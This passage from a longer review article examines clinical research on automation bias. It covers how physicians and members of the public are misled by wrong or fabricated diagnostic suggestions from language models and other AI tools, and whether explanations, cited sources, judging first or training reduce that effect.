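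*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

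| | Accurate recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score (%) | 84.9 | 73.3 | −14.0 |
| First diagnosis correct (%) | 90.5 | 76.1 | −18.3 |

These averages include the three cases with accurate advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered first-diagnosis accuracy on the other three by about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

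It isn't clear whether any of the errors were invented facts about a patient. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, calls the flawed recommendations hallucinations, but describes them only as containing "deliberately flawed diagnostic information" that a trained doctor should be able to identify. The result is therefore good evidence about wrong advice, but only indirect evidence about fabricated findings.

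Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs with help from an image-recognition program that was wrong about a fifth of the time. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. However, without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much further. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the corresponding figure with accurate advice was 90.5%.

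*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an older experiment in which experience didn't fully protect radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and the experiment didn't involve a language model.

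Physicians who interview the patient themselves can test a suggestion by asking about it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study of 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians and simulated patients. In a random selection of these consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. The physician's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

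The assistant also generated diagnoses in consultations where the physician couldn't see them, which made it possible to separate the influence of a wrong suggestion from mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 38.8% of unaided consultations and 55.8% of aided ones. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

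The cases were unusually difficult, and one of the researchers works for the assistant's maker. The main outcomes were diagnoses, consultation time and the physicians' opinions of the assistant, so they don't show whether a wrong suggestion also led physicians to ask less useful questions.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients who consult a chatbot at home often have no clinician to check its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study of 1,298 adults in the UK published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage in this situation. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

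The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use any other source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. The next table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Relevant condition named (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
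| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants who used a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. On average, the models identified one about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included one at least a further 34 points less often than the conversations did. The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

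Missing information seems to explain much of the first loss. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misread what people had written. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia".

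The second loss arose because participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues didn't count fabricated findings, so their results can't show how many of these failures involved one. Participants could have caught an invented symptom by rereading the scenario, and some did steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes. But knowing the facts evidently wasn't enough for participants to judge which diagnosis fitted them. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models may generate better questions.

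The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A simulated patient correcting an invented finding is therefore weak evidence that a real patient would.

### Showing reasons and sources

Developers often add an explanation to a diagnosis so that people can judge it. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 points with one.

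The explanations presented ambiguous features as signs of the predicted disease more often than they described signs absent from the photograph, which they rarely did. One described the two halves of a harmless mole as mismatched, a warning sign of melanoma. This is close to a fabricated finding, and participants believed such explanations even though they could see the mole.

Explanations didn't clearly help clinicians either. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with a deliberately biased AI model. Without AI help, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

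Showing physicians a model's sources can help them but also make some errors harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered exam questions about skin disease. They then saw a model's answer with passages from a textbook and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

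The risk was in cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Some may have judged a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly vary the passages' quality.

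The passages came from medical literature, and none of these trials tested links to the patient's own words. Linking each finding to those words would let a physician quickly spot any that were invented. Quick checks probably matter, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

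### Judging first, and training

Clinicians may be less likely to copy an AI's diagnosis if they are asked for their own before seeing it. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders and recommend that the clinician go first. When physicians saw the AI's prediction and a language model's explanation first, the share classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher.

That measure is imprecise. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the AI also got right. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image would miss two images in a row 78% of the time, and could easily be classed as deferential. This makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, though it doesn't explain the difference between the two orders. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

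Two more studies leave the benefit of judging first uncertain. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) required medical students to form their own judgement before they saw AI-written notes, and found that the AI had little effect on the quality of the students' final notes. They suggest that the required first step may explain why the effect was small.

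Making a diagnosis before seeing the model's doesn't help a clinician detect a fabricated finding if the model's summary is their only information. The fabricated calf swelling would influence the clinician's diagnosis just as it influenced the model's. To avoid this, the clinician would have to examine the patient or read the original conversation before reading the summary.

Training alone doesn't solve the problem, since all the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

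Tandon (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals*, developed a questionnaire from 12 interviews and a survey of 452 professionals. Those who were more aware of errors caused by poor data or records tended to be more confident in their diagnoses, but awareness of errors arising in the model's reasoning was not associated with greater confidence.

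A self-report scale can show how aware professionals think they are and how confident they feel, but not whether they would notice an invented finding. Greater confidence is no improvement if the diagnosis is wrong. One of the interviews gives a better idea of what detection involves. A model had suggested acute kidney failure because of an abnormal blood result, which the physician traced to an earlier hospital admission. To measure that skill, researchers would have to plant false findings in summaries, give professionals access to the original records, and count how many errors they catch and how many true findings they wrongly reject.
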